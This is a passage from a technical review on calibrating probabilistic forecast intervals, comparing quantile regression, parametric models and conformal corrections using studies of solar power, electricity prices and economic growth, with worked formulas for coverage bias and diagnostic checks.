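The studies of the six solar sites and of German prices compare methods mainly by CRPS, which gives little information about the bounds of an interval. Gneiting, Lerch and Schulz (2023), in *Probabilistic solar forecasting*, also report interval widths and the check loss in the tails. They trained two neural networks on three years of data from seven US weather stations and used them to forecast hourly irradiance a day ahead throughout 2020. Both networks used the same weather forecasts, but one produced a truncated normal distribution and the other a flexible curve of quantiles. The table gives averages over the seven stations, in watts per square metre, for intervals with a nominal coverage of 83.3%.

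| Measure | Normal network | Quantile network |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 49.7 | 48.3 |
| Check loss, lower bound | 18.4 | 16.4 |
| Check loss, upper bound | 11.6 | 10.5 |
| Interval width | 206 | 237 |

The quantile network's CRPS was 2.8% lower than the normal network's, and the check loss of its two bounds was 10% lower. The normal network's intervals were 13% narrower, and they covered less than their nominal share of outcomes at six of the seven stations.

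The interval score weighs the narrower intervals against the extra misses. At this nominal coverage, it is 12 times the sum of the two check losses, which gives 361 for the normal network and 324 for the quantile network. Subtracting the widths leaves penalties of 155 and 87 for misses. The normal network's intervals were 31 watts per square metre narrower, but its penalties were 68 higher.

### Gains from a more flexible model

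Many studies introduce quantile regression and a neural network together, so it is hard to tell which one improved the forecasts. Mayer, Baran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-processing of ensemble photovoltaic power forecasts with distributional and quantile regression methods*, tested enough combinations to separate their effects. They forecast the output of seven Hungarian solar plants 24 to 48 hours ahead, at 15-minute intervals, by running 51 weather forecasts through a physical model of each plant. They fitted the calibration methods to data from 2019 to 2022 and tested them on 2023.

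The seven methods compared include linear and neural versions of both approaches. The parametric versions use a normal distribution, with any probability below zero moved to zero and any above the plant's capacity moved to that capacity. The table gives the CRPS as a percentage of average daytime production. The raw ensemble scored 21.33%.

| Distribution | Linear model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
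| Normal, with limits | 18.95 | 18.58 |
| Quantiles | 18.65 | 18.18 |

Replacing the normal distribution with quantiles reduced the CRPS by 1.6% for the linear models and 2.2% for the networks. Replacing the linear model with a network reduced it by 2.0% for the normal distribution and 2.5% for quantiles. Making both changes reduced it by 4.1%. These gains are small compared with the benefit of calibrating at all. Linear EMOS with a normal distribution reduced the CRPS of the raw ensemble by 11.1%, three-quarters of the best network's 14.7% reduction.

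The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the distribution. Linear EMOS used three summaries of the ensemble, while linear quantile regression used all 51 members in sorted order. Mayer and colleagues also ran 100 trials per plant to choose the settings of each quantile network but used the same design for the normal network at every plant, so tuning may explain some of the difference in accuracy between the networks.

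Two other quantile networks, both designed to prevent crossing, scored 18.19% and 18.20%. Preventing crossing therefore made almost no difference to accuracy here either.

Mayer and colleagues compared each pair of methods with 287 significance tests, one for each plant at each of 41 times of day. Linear quantile regression was significantly better than linear EMOS in 59% of the tests and never significantly worse. The basic quantile network was significantly better than linear quantile regression in 62%.

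However, the network's advantage over linear quantile regression was mostly in the middle of the distribution. Linear quantile regression did well at levels up to 30% and above 90%, but fell behind in between. The normal network nearly matched the quantile networks between 20% and 70%, but lost some accuracy at the extremes. A forecaster who only needs the bounds of a 95% interval therefore has less reason to use a network than one would infer from the CRPS.

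The normal distribution fits solar power poorly because clouds can cut output far below a clear-sky forecast, but nothing can raise it much above. On mornings when clear skies were forecast, the parametric methods gave narrow intervals, while the quantile methods gave intervals that extended much further down to allow for the chance that the forecast was wrong. This made the quantile methods' intervals less sharp but better calibrated. The reliability term was 0.46% for linear quantile regression, compared with 1.66% for linear EMOS.

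Every calibrated method had almost perfect coverage between 8:00 and 14:00 UTC, while the raw ensemble's nominal 96.2% intervals covered at most about two-thirds of outcomes. Nearer sunrise and sunset, the best quantile methods kept their coverage better than the parametric ones, but even they failed at the earliest and latest hours.

### Predictors and the penalty

The predictors often matter more than the calibration method. At the six sites that Le Gal La Salle and colleagues studied, replacing a single weather forecast with the ensemble mean reduced the CRPS of quantile regression by 2% to 11%. Adding the ensemble variance reduced it by a further 10% at Desert Rock and 7% at Langley, but only 0.2% in Hawaii.

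To explain the difference between sites, Le Gal La Salle and colleagues compared occasions with similar forecast irradiance. In Hawaii, the members' spread had almost no relation to the spread of the outcomes, but the relation was much stronger at Desert Rock and Langley. EMOS can also use the members' spread.

A penalty would have made little difference in any of these comparisons. The quantile regressions for irradiance and German prices had only one or two predictors. Those for the Hungarian plants had 52 coefficients per quantile level, but each plant had about 70,000 past outcomes, of which about 1,750 should lie below the 2.5% quantile. Neighbouring 15-minute outcomes are similar, so these contain less information than 1,750 independent ones, but still far more than the nine or so expected below that quantile in the 364-day electricity studies.

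Evidence that the penalty helps comes from comparisons between quantile methods. On German electricity prices, for example, the lasso reduced the check loss of the interval bounds by 9% to 28%. Ben Bouallègue's sharper solar forecasts are weaker evidence, because the penalized version also had extra weather variables.

These gains cannot be added to the 1% to 4% gain from replacing a normal distribution. Part of the lasso's gain comes from recovering accuracy lost by estimating too many coefficients, and a forecaster could avoid that loss by averaging the 25 forecasts first. To measure how much penalized quantile regression improves on a variance adjustment, a study would have to give both methods the same informative predictors and shrink the coefficients of both.

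### Training data and lead times

Quantile regression had plenty of training data in the solar comparisons, at least a year at each site. In Hungary, even EMOS became less accurate when Mayer and colleagues shortened its training period from four years to three, two or one. They did not repeat the whole comparison with less data, but they suggest that parametric methods may do best when data are scarce, because their fixed distribution shape rules out implausible results.

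Casado (2019) shows in *Calibration of DNI ensemble forecasts with quantile regression* how quantile regression can fail with a short training period. Casado calibrated forecasts of direct sunlight at Badajoz, Spain, fitting each regression to only the preceding 30 or 60 days. Calibration reduced the average CRPS from about 120 to 100 watts per square metre. But when the weather changed after a long settled period, even a regression with one linear predictor sometimes gave nonsensical results.

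Training forecasts that are close together provide little information about slope. Suppose they all fall between 750 and 850. Two lines for the upper bound, one with a slope of 0.5 and the other with a slope of 1.5, meet at 800. They differ by at most 50 over the training data, which gives little basis for choosing between them, but at a forecast of 200 they differ by 600.

Casado addressed the problem by capping the calibrated forecasts at physically possible values, but a cap does not correct errors within those values. Casado also warns that adding predictors may make the problem worse, even with a penalty. A variance adjustment that estimates only one standard deviation cannot misestimate a slope, but a standard deviation from a period of settled weather will probably be too small when the weather changes.

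The shortest calibration window in the electricity study was 28 days. Only 0.7 outcomes in that window would be expected to fall below the 2.5% quantile, so its estimates of the outer quantiles are very uncertain. Lipiecki and colleagues averaged the distributions from all four windows, which reduced the dependence on any one of them. Conformal prediction, which has no slope to estimate, varied less between windows than quantile regression, and isotonic distributional regression varied the most.

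These studies provide little evidence on how the comparison changes with lead time, since nearly all of their forecasts are for the next day. Casado found similar results for the first, second and third days ahead, but did not test a parametric method. The ocean-temperature comparison extends to 36 months, but it has too few independent outcomes to be conclusive. As lead time grows, forecasts become less informative and their errors look more like the outcome's departures from its long-run average. Quantile regression is then more likely to help with skewed outcomes, such as sunlight, than with outcomes that are close to normal.

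### Tests on economic growth

Economists use quantile regression to estimate how badly an economy might do, for example the 5% quantile of GDP growth over the next year. They call this growth-at-risk. The predictors are usually measures of financial conditions, such as credit spreads, because recessions often follow financial stress. The data are scarce, since 50 years of quarterly figures contain 200 outcomes, of which only ten should fall below the 5% quantile.

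Brownlees and Souza (2021), in *Backtesting global Growth-at-Risk*, compared quantile regression with GARCH models on 24 OECD countries. The two performed similarly on data not used for fitting, and if anything the standard GARCH model was more accurate. That model needs no financial data, only past errors in forecasting growth.

Poor predictors may have put quantile regression at a disadvantage. Bini and Mueck (2021), in *Why is Growth at Risk?*, worked with 18 of the same countries and report that Brownlees and Souza used a global average for the ten that had no financial conditions index of their own. Four others had incomplete series. Bini and Mueck put financial variables into a GARCH model through a few common factors and found that these variables helped predict low growth, especially in times of severe financial stress. The variables may therefore contain useful information that quantile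 regression did not use well.

Carriero, Clark and Marcellino (2022), in *Capturing Macroeconomic Tail Risks with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions*, reached a similar result for the United States, one and four quarters ahead. Their parametric model forecasts five variables together, including growth, inflation and unemployment, and lets the variance of each drift randomly over time. It performed about as well as quantile regression, measured by the check loss in the tails and by a version of the CRPS that gives the tails more weight. When they replaced the financial conditions index with a measure of market turbulence, the parametric model was better. An earlier version, Carriero, Clark and Marcellino (2020), also reported some gains over quantile regression in ordinary point and density forecasts.

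Estimates of the lower quantile of growth vary much more over time than those of the upper quantile. Carriero and colleagues show that a normal distribution can produce this pattern if its mean falls while its variance rises. Suppose the forecast for growth has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in normal times, and mean −2 and standard deviation 2 as a recession begins. The 5% quantile falls from −1.65 to −5.29, while the 95% quantile falls only from 1.65 to 1.29. This difference may look like skewness, which a normal distribution cannot represent, but both distributions are symmetric.

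For solar power, the skewness remains even when the forecaster knows the situation, because a clear-sky forecast can be much too high but hardly too low. A normal distribution cannot reproduce this skewness, whatever its mean and variance. For growth, the apparent skewness may come mostly from changes between situations, which a model with a changing variance can follow.

Carriero and colleagues also report that in their earlier work on estimating current-quarter growth from many economic indicators, regressions with a changing variance performed better than quantile regression. Both methods used Bayesian shrinkage, which works like a penalty. This is close to the comparison missing from the solar and electricity studies. It favours the parametric method, but for a series with few observations and little clear skewness.

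## Why calibrated intervals miss, and how to repair them

Intervals that fit past errors well can still miss too many later outcomes. The cause may be too few past errors in the tails, too many predictors, too strong a penalty, or past errors that no longer resemble new ones. The forecaster has to identify the cause because fixing one problem can make another worse. For example, a stronger penalty reduces overfitting but can keep the bounds from adjusting enough in volatile periods.

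### Too few errors in the tails

Suppose the n past errors at one lead time are independent and normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The upper bound of a 95% interval should then lie 1.96σ above the forecast. The forecaster can estimate this distance by the 97.5% sample quantile of the errors or by 1.96 times their estimated standard deviation.

For the sample quantile, start with the share of errors below the true quantile, which has a standard error of $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$. Dividing by the density of the errors at that point, 0.0584/σ, turns an error in the share into an error in the quantile:

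$$\frac{\sqrt{0.975\times0.025}}{\sqrt n}\cdot\frac{\sigma}{0.0584}=\frac{2.67\,\sigma}{\sqrt n}.$$

For the variance method, each squared error has variance 2σ⁴, so the estimated variance has a standard error of $\sigma^2\sqrt{2/n}$. A small change in the variance changes the standard deviation by 1/(2σ) times as much, which gives

$$1.96\cdot\frac{1}{2\sigma}\cdot\sigma^2\sqrt{\frac2n}=\frac{1.39\,\sigma}{\sqrt n}.$$

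The quantile's standard error is 1.93 times as large. Standard errors fall with the square root of the sample size, so the quantile method needs 1.93² ≈ 3.7 times as many forecast errors to be equally accurate.

About half of this disadvantage, on a ratio scale, comes from ignoring symmetry. The variance method uses errors below the forecast to help set the upper bound. Taking the 95% quantile of the absolute errors does the same, and gives a standard error of 1.86σ/√n. For the same precision, it needs only 1.8 times as many errors as the variance method.

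If the errors are not normal, the variance method also has a bias that does not shrink with n. For the shifted exponential errors in the earlier example, the correct upper bound is 2.69, but the variance method's bound approaches 1.96 as n grows. The variance method still has a much smaller standard error, 2.77/√n compared with 6.24/√n for the sample quantile. By these large-sample formulas, the sample quantile has the lower mean squared error once n reaches about 60.

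Heavy tails without skewness cause much less bias. For a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, the correct bound is 1.99, so the bias is only 0.03. The variance method is more accurate until there are about 8,000 forecast errors. At the 95% level, skewness is therefore a much better reason than heavy tails to estimate quantiles.

A forecaster who needs very high coverage can assume a shape for the tail alone. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, do this for river flow one day ahead, where a missed flood is costly. They fit a generalized Pareto distribution, the standard model for values above a high threshold, to the largest errors. If a share $1-q_0$ of the errors exceeds the threshold v, a more extreme quantile is

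$$v+\frac{s}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{1-q_0}{1-q}\right)^{\xi}-1\right],$$

where s is the scale of the tail and ξ its heaviness. If 10% of errors exceed 1.5, s is 0.5 and ξ is 0.2, the 99.9% quantile is 1.5 + 2.5 × (100^0.2 − 1) = 5.3. This estimate can be too low in small samples, so Pasche and colleagues recommend the upper end of a confidence interval for it. In their flood application, the method improved on the usual empirical quantiles, which gave either infinitely wide intervals or too little coverage. But it still needs a reasonable number of errors above the threshold, so it would not help with only five calibration windows.

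### Too many predictors

Quantile regression can also cover too little when there is plenty of data in total but not much per predictor. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, worked out by how much. They assume that the outcomes follow a linear model with normally distributed predictors, and that the forecaster fits the right model without a penalty. With p predictors and n independent outcomes, an upper bound at level q has coverage of about

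$$q-\Big(q-\frac12\Big)\frac pn$$

when p and n are both large and p/n is small. The shape of the noise does not matter. A 90% bound with ten outcomes per predictor covers about 86%.

If the lower bound falls short by the same amount, a central interval covers roughly its nominal share times (1 − p/n). With the 25 price forecasts (p) and 364 days (n) in the electricity studies, a nominal 95% interval would cover about 88.5%. This is only a rough guide because prices on neighbouring days are not independent.

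Calibrated intervals miss mainly because of errors in the slopes. An error in a slope puts the bound too high in some situations and too low in others. Lowering the bound loses more coverage than raising it by the same amount gains, because outcomes are more common closer to the centre. Suppose the noise is standard normal and the 97.5% bound is too high by 0.5 half the time and too low by 0.5 the other half. Coverage is 99.3% when the bound is too high and 92.8% when it is too low, which averages 96.0%. An error in the intercept can push coverage either way, depending on the noise.

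In simulations with 100 predictors, Bai and colleagues found coverage very close to what their full theory predicts. The short formula was accurate at almost all ratios of predictors to observations (p/n) for 80% bounds, but only at small ratios for 90% and 95% bounds. *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2025) reports 90% bounds fitted to 300 simulated outcomes. The bias was visible with 15 predictors. With 90 predictors, more than 20% of outcomes exceeded the bound instead of the intended 10%, compared with 22% under the formula.

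The evidence from real data is less clear. Bai and colleagues fitted linear 90% bounds to six data sets. In the five with at least 44 observations per predictor, coverage was between 89.5% and 90.1%. The sixth, on crime in US communities, had 16 observations per predictor. Its coverage was 88.6%, while the formula predicts 87.5%. The standard deviation over eight random splits was 1.5 points, so this result supports the formula only weakly. A large neural network covered only 63% of outcomes on the same data.

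One remedy is to fit the bound at a higher level than the nominal one. Solving the formula for the level that gives coverage q yields

$$q'=\frac{q-p/(2n)}{1-p/n}.$$

For a 90% bound with p/n = 0.1, q′ is 94.4%. For a 97.5% bound, q′ reaches 100% when p/n is 0.05, so the forecaster needs more than 20 outcomes per predictor, or over 500 days of outcomes with 25 predictors. In simulations with 90% bounds, Gibbs and colleagues found that raising the level restored coverage up to p/n = 0.1, but no level was high enough at larger ratios.

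They therefore combine a higher level with a ridge penalty. For each λ, they search for the level that gives the right coverage on held-out outcomes. Among the values of λ for which such a level exists, they choose the one that makes misses least correlated with the predictors. Adjusting λ alone could also restore coverage, but it typically required so much shrinkage that the coefficients became less accurate.

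Gibbs and colleagues show that computing leave-one-out coverage takes only one fit for each combination of λ and level, rather than the 364 normally needed to leave out each outcome in turn. The linear program behind quantile regression gives each past outcome a multiplier, which measures how much the minimum loss would change if that outcome rose slightly. If the multiplier is negative, a bound fitted to the other outcomes would have been above that outcome, so the share of negative multipliers is the leave-one-out coverage. Their proof assumes independent observations. In a time series, the days on either side of the omitted day stay in the fit, so the estimate may be too optimistic.

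Unpenalized quantile regression missed more outcomes as the number of predictors grew, both on the crime data (400 training observations) and on a data set of news articles (200). The combined adjustment kept the coverage of 90% intervals close to 90%. Its intervals were also narrower than those of a method that held out a quarter of the data for calibration.

### Too strong a penalty

A penalty can leave average coverage intact while making coverage wrong in particular situations. This follows from the condition that the fitted coefficients satisfy. At the minimum of the check loss plus a ridge penalty,

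$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}x_{tj}\big(1\{u_t<0\}-q\big)=-2\lambda\beta_j,$$

apart from a small adjustment for outcomes exactly on the bound. The forecaster does not penalize the intercept, so for it the right-hand side is zero and x is always 1. The equation then requires a share q of the training outcomes to lie below the bound, however large λ is. For a predictor that raises the upper bound, the right-hand side is negative, so too few outcomes lie below the bound when that predictor is high. Gibbs and colleagues derive the corresponding bias for new outcomes.

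With the lasso, the right-hand side is −λ for any positive coefficient. Suppose 73 of 364 days are turbulent, and a predictor equals 1 on those days and 0 otherwise. Earlier, a λ of 6 suited 97.5% bounds for predictors with a standard deviation of 1. This predictor has a standard deviation of 0.4, so the equivalent λ is 2.4. The turbulent days then have 1.8 + 2.4 = 4.2 misses above the bound, or 5.8%, and the calm days have 7.3 − 2.4 = 4.9, or 1.7%, while the overall miss rate is still 2.5%.

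If the penalty removes the predictor, the interval has the same width every day. Suppose the errors are normal, with a standard deviation of 1 on calm days and 3 on the 20% of days that are turbulent. An interval of ±3.47 covers 95% of outcomes on average, but 99.9% on calm days and 75% on turbulent ones.

He and Yang (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting*, found gaps of this size in simulations where the noise depended on two predictors. They divided the outcomes into four groups by whether each predictor was low or high. Nominal 90% intervals based on plain quantiles of past absolute errors covered 89.8% of outcomes overall, but 99.5% in the least noisy group and 70.6% in the noisiest.

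Their own method gives more weight to past errors from situations similar to the current one. Its intervals covered between 89.3% and 90.0% of outcomes in each group and were 9% narrower on average. The average deviation from 90% was 1.5 percentage points, the same as perfect intervals would show by chance with about 250 outcomes per group.

On hourly output from a Texas wind farm, this method was less successful when it estimated the two bounds separately, and coverage fell to 81% in one of the four groups. A version that used absolute errors, which make the intervals symmetric, had coverage of 89% to 91% in every group. The separate bounds probably did worse because of the larger standard errors calculated above, since each tail is estimated from only a few similar past situations.

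In penalized quantile regression, the simplest remedy is to exempt a few important predictors from the penalty. If the forecaster adds an unpenalized indicator for turbulent periods, the right-hand side of the condition is zero for that indicator too, so each bound has correct coverage on the turbulent training days. Each exemption adds a coefficient that can overfit, so it makes sense only for groups with enough misses to estimate a bound.

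### Dependent errors and errors that change

Forecasters often start a new forecast at every step, which produces many forecast errors to measure but makes the forecast windows overlap. Two 12-month forecasts issued a month apart share 11 months. If the series is a random walk with normal steps, their errors have a correlation of 11/12, which falls by 1/12 for each additional month between them.

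For estimating the standard deviation, n such errors at lead time k are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+\dfrac{(k-1)(2k-1)}{3k}}$$

independent ones. With 120 monthly origins and k = 12, this is 15. Using only windows that do not overlap would give ten errors. Overlapping windows are therefore still worth having.

He and Yang give a more general result for errors from a single series whose behaviour does not change over time. If each error depends on a stretch of D + 1 observations, the extra calibration error from overlap is at most proportional to $\sqrt{D/n}$, where n is the number of errors. Quadrupling n halves this limit. They also show that the extra calibration error does not depend on D alone, because some ways of computing errors from the same stretch of data are much easier to calibrate than others.

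The effect on average coverage can be smaller. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, studied intervals based on quantiles of past errors, for a model trained on separate data. If the model uses the last L observations, average coverage falls short of nominal by at most

$$\frac{\tau+L}{n-L+1}+2\beta(\tau),$$

where β(τ) measures the dependence that remains between parts of the series τ steps apart. The forecaster can use whichever τ gives the smallest bound. With 1,000 observations, L = 24 and negligible dependence beyond 24 steps, the shortfall is at most 4.9 percentage points. This helps to explain why simple calibration often works on time series. But the result is about coverage averaged over many possible series, and coverage in the one series that the forecaster has can be further from nominal.

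None of this helps if the errors change. Lade, J. and Kumar (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting*, trained a ridge regression on 500 steps of a simulated series that later rose by 5. The model's errors then had a mean of 3.99 and a standard deviation of 1.03. Widening an interval centred on the old forecasts can restore 90% coverage, but it needs a width of 8.67, compared with only about 3.43 for an interval with the right centre.

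### Conformalized quantile regression

Conformalized quantile regression corrects the fitted bounds using outcomes that played no part in the fit. If the bounds for past case i are $l_i$ and $u_i$, the score of the outcome $y_i$ is

$$s_i=\max(l_i-y_i,\; y_i-u_i).$$

The score is positive if the outcome lies outside the interval and negative if it lies inside. For coverage 1 − α with n calibration outcomes, the forecaster takes Q to be the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up. The corrected interval runs from l − Q to u + Q.

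Suppose the nine calibration scores for an 80% interval are −3.0, −2.2, −1.5, −1.1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 2.5. The original intervals contain six of the nine outcomes. Because 10 × 0.8 = 8, Q is the eighth-smallest score, 0.9. An interval from 39 to 57 becomes 38.1 to 57.9, and one from 79 to 112 becomes 78.1 to 112.9. If the original intervals had been too wide, Q would have been negative and would have narrowed them. The constant ζ in the ocean-temperature intervals is a similar correction, but Bonas and colleagues chose it on the same errors they had used to fit the curves.

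The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally likely. The new score then has the same chance of taking each of the ten ranks, so it is no larger than the eighth-smallest old score with probability 8/10. This requires no other assumption about the distribution, and it holds even if the original bounds are bad. But time series usually violate exchangeability, because large errors cluster and a permanent change can make all the old scores too small.

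Even with exchangeable data, coverage is guaranteed only on average over many calibration sets. For independent cases with continuous scores, Pasche and colleagues give the distribution of coverage for a single set. At a 95% target, its standard deviation is 2.2 percentage points with 99 calibration outcomes and 1.1 with 364. With fewer than 19 outcomes, the position exceeds n and the interval is infinitely wide. The correction also adds the same amount in every situation, so it cannot repair bounds that are too narrow in turbulent periods and too wide in calm ones.

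Holding out data for calibration leaves less for training, which is a problem when the record is short. Jensen, Bianchi and Anfinsen (2022), in *Ensemble Conformalized Quantile Regression for Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, avoid holding out data by training several quantile models on separate parts of the record. They score each past outcome with the models not trained on it, and replace the oldest scores as new outcomes arrive. They report that, on five real data sets, the resulting intervals were valid and narrower than those of existing methods. However, some of the models that score an early outcome were trained on later data, which a live forecaster would not have.

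### Adaptive corrections for each lead time

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, changes the target after every outcome. If $\alpha_t$ is the current target for the share of misses, the next one is

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-m_t),$$

where $m_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, one miss raises the level of the next interval from 90% to 90.45%, and nine hits bring it back. In the long run, the share of misses approaches α even if the errors change. At a lead time of 24 steps, though, the forecaster learns of a miss only 24 steps later and issues many more intervals in the meantime.

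Lade and colleagues run a separate correction at each lead time, with its own $\alpha_t$ and its own record of the last 200 errors. They also estimate the forecast's bias at each lead time with the running average $b_{t+1}=0.95\,b_t+0.05\,e_t$, where $e_t$ is the latest error. If the estimated bias is large compared with the usual size of the errors, they shift the interval by this estimate and compute its width from the errors minus the estimate. Otherwise they leave the centre unchanged, to avoid correcting for noise.

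They compared the adaptive method with and without the bias correction at lead times of 1, 5, 12 and 24 steps. The table gives the interval score for nominal 90% intervals, averaged over those lead times and two forecasting models.

| Data | Without bias correction | With bias correction |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, level and variance change | 10.06 | 8.38 |
| Simulated, level changes | 6.95 | 6.04 |
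| Simulated, variance changes | 6.77 | 6.79 |
| Simulated, no change | 5.08 | 5.09 |
| Household electricity use | 4.30 | 4.55 |
| Transformer temperature | 11.33 | 12.19 |
| Air temperature | 8.84 | 10.18 |

When both level and variance changed, the score fell by 17% while coverage stayed at 89.8%. All of the improvement came from the ridge regression, whose score fell by 32%. The other model, a random walk, adjusts to a new level by itself, and its score did not improve.

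On the three real data sets, the correction made the score 6% to 15% worse. Lade and colleagues call this result neutral because it was not statistically significant. But they used a one-sided test for improvement, which cannot detect harm, and had only eight runs per data set. Forecasters should probably use the bias correction only when there is clear evidence of a lasting bias. Lade and colleagues also did not compare separate corrections with a single one for all lead times, so their experiments do not show how much the separation helps.

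The intervals in these tests are symmetric around a point forecast. A forecaster could apply the same updates to quantile regression by using the scores from the previous section, and Lade and colleagues suggest this as future work. Adapting over time does not ensure the right coverage in each situation. In He and Yang's simulation with varying noise, adaptive conformal inference had 90.0% coverage overall but 71.4% in the noisiest group.

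Some users need every outcome along the path to fall inside its interval. If misses at ten lead times were independent, ten 95% intervals would all contain their outcomes only 60% of the time. The usual remedy for 95% joint coverage is to divide the permitted 5% miss rate equally among the lead times, which gives ten 99.5% intervals.

This remedy is often too cautious because errors at neighbouring lead times resemble each other. In forecasts of wind power over ten hours, a version of it covered 97.8% of paths instead of the nominal 90%. He and Yang instead divide each squared error by the recent average squared error at that lead time, then calibrate the mean of the ten ratios. Their method covered 90.4% of paths, with regions 13% smaller per lead time. On bicycle rentals, the regions were only 2% smaller.

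### The same correction for a variance-based interval

Conformal correction does not require quantile regression. Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2021), in *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems*, treat the correction as a general calibration step for any method that produces intervals, including one that builds normal intervals from an estimated variance. Their study covers independent data, so the same caution about time series applies.

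For the spline method, the forecaster can divide each past absolute error by the smoothed standard deviation at its lead time, sort the $n$ scaled errors from smallest to largest, and replace 1.96 with the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. If that value is 2.3, the interval is the forecast plus or minus $2.3\,\tilde\sigma_k$. Ten windows with 20 lead times each give 200 scaled errors for this one multiplier, although errors from the same window are dependent. The forecaster should estimate the standard deviations from other windows to keep the test fair.

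This corrects average coverage when the errors are not normal, but the interval remains symmetric. Taking separate quantiles of the scaled errors on each side also allows for skewness, although estimating the tails separately gives larger standard errors. The interval then has the right shape on average, and its width still changes with lead time. It does not respond to predictors unless the variance model includes them.

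### Checks to run

A forecaster should measure coverage separately for each lead time, tail and regime, and check whether the differences are larger than chance would produce. For $m$ independent forecasts with true coverage $c$, the standard error of empirical coverage is $\sqrt{c(1-c)/m}$. The table gives this standard error for 95% intervals, in percentage points.

| Forecasts | Standard error of coverage | Standard error of misses in one tail | Expected misses in one tail |
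|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 364 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 25 |

With 76 forecasts, an observed coverage of 90% is two standard errors below the nominal 95%. Detecting a miss rate of 5% in one tail, instead of the expected 2.5%, takes 156 forecasts at the same threshold. With 36 lead times, one or two will probably be more than two standard errors off by chance, so a steady decline in coverage with lead time is better evidence of a problem than a single bad value.

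To allow for dependence, the forecaster can divide the test period into long blocks and compute coverage in each. If coverage has a standard deviation of 6 percentage points across ten blocks, the standard error of average coverage is 6/√10 ≈ 1.9 percentage points. The blocks should be several times longer than the lead time.

Misses on one side of the interval can come from bias or skewness. The mean error helps to tell them apart, since bias moves it away from zero and skewness alone does not. If coverage is right on the training data but too low on later data, the forecaster can refit with fewer predictors. If that improves coverage, the model was probably overfitting. A sudden drop in coverage after a certain date suggests that the errors changed. Runs of misses suggest that the width responds too slowly, but at lead time k, overlapping forecasts can also cause runs of up to k steps.

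Regimes have to depend only on what the forecaster knew when issuing the forecast, such as the ensemble's spread or the predicted price. If the forecaster selects the days when prices turned out to be extreme, even perfect intervals will seem to fail, because extreme prices are more likely to fall outside them.

The test outcomes also have to be new, because any outcomes the forecaster used to choose λ, the level or the conformal correction will show better coverage than later ones. If the record is short, setting aside the outcomes already used may leave too few for a useful test, and the forecaster then has to keep checking coverage as live forecasts come due.
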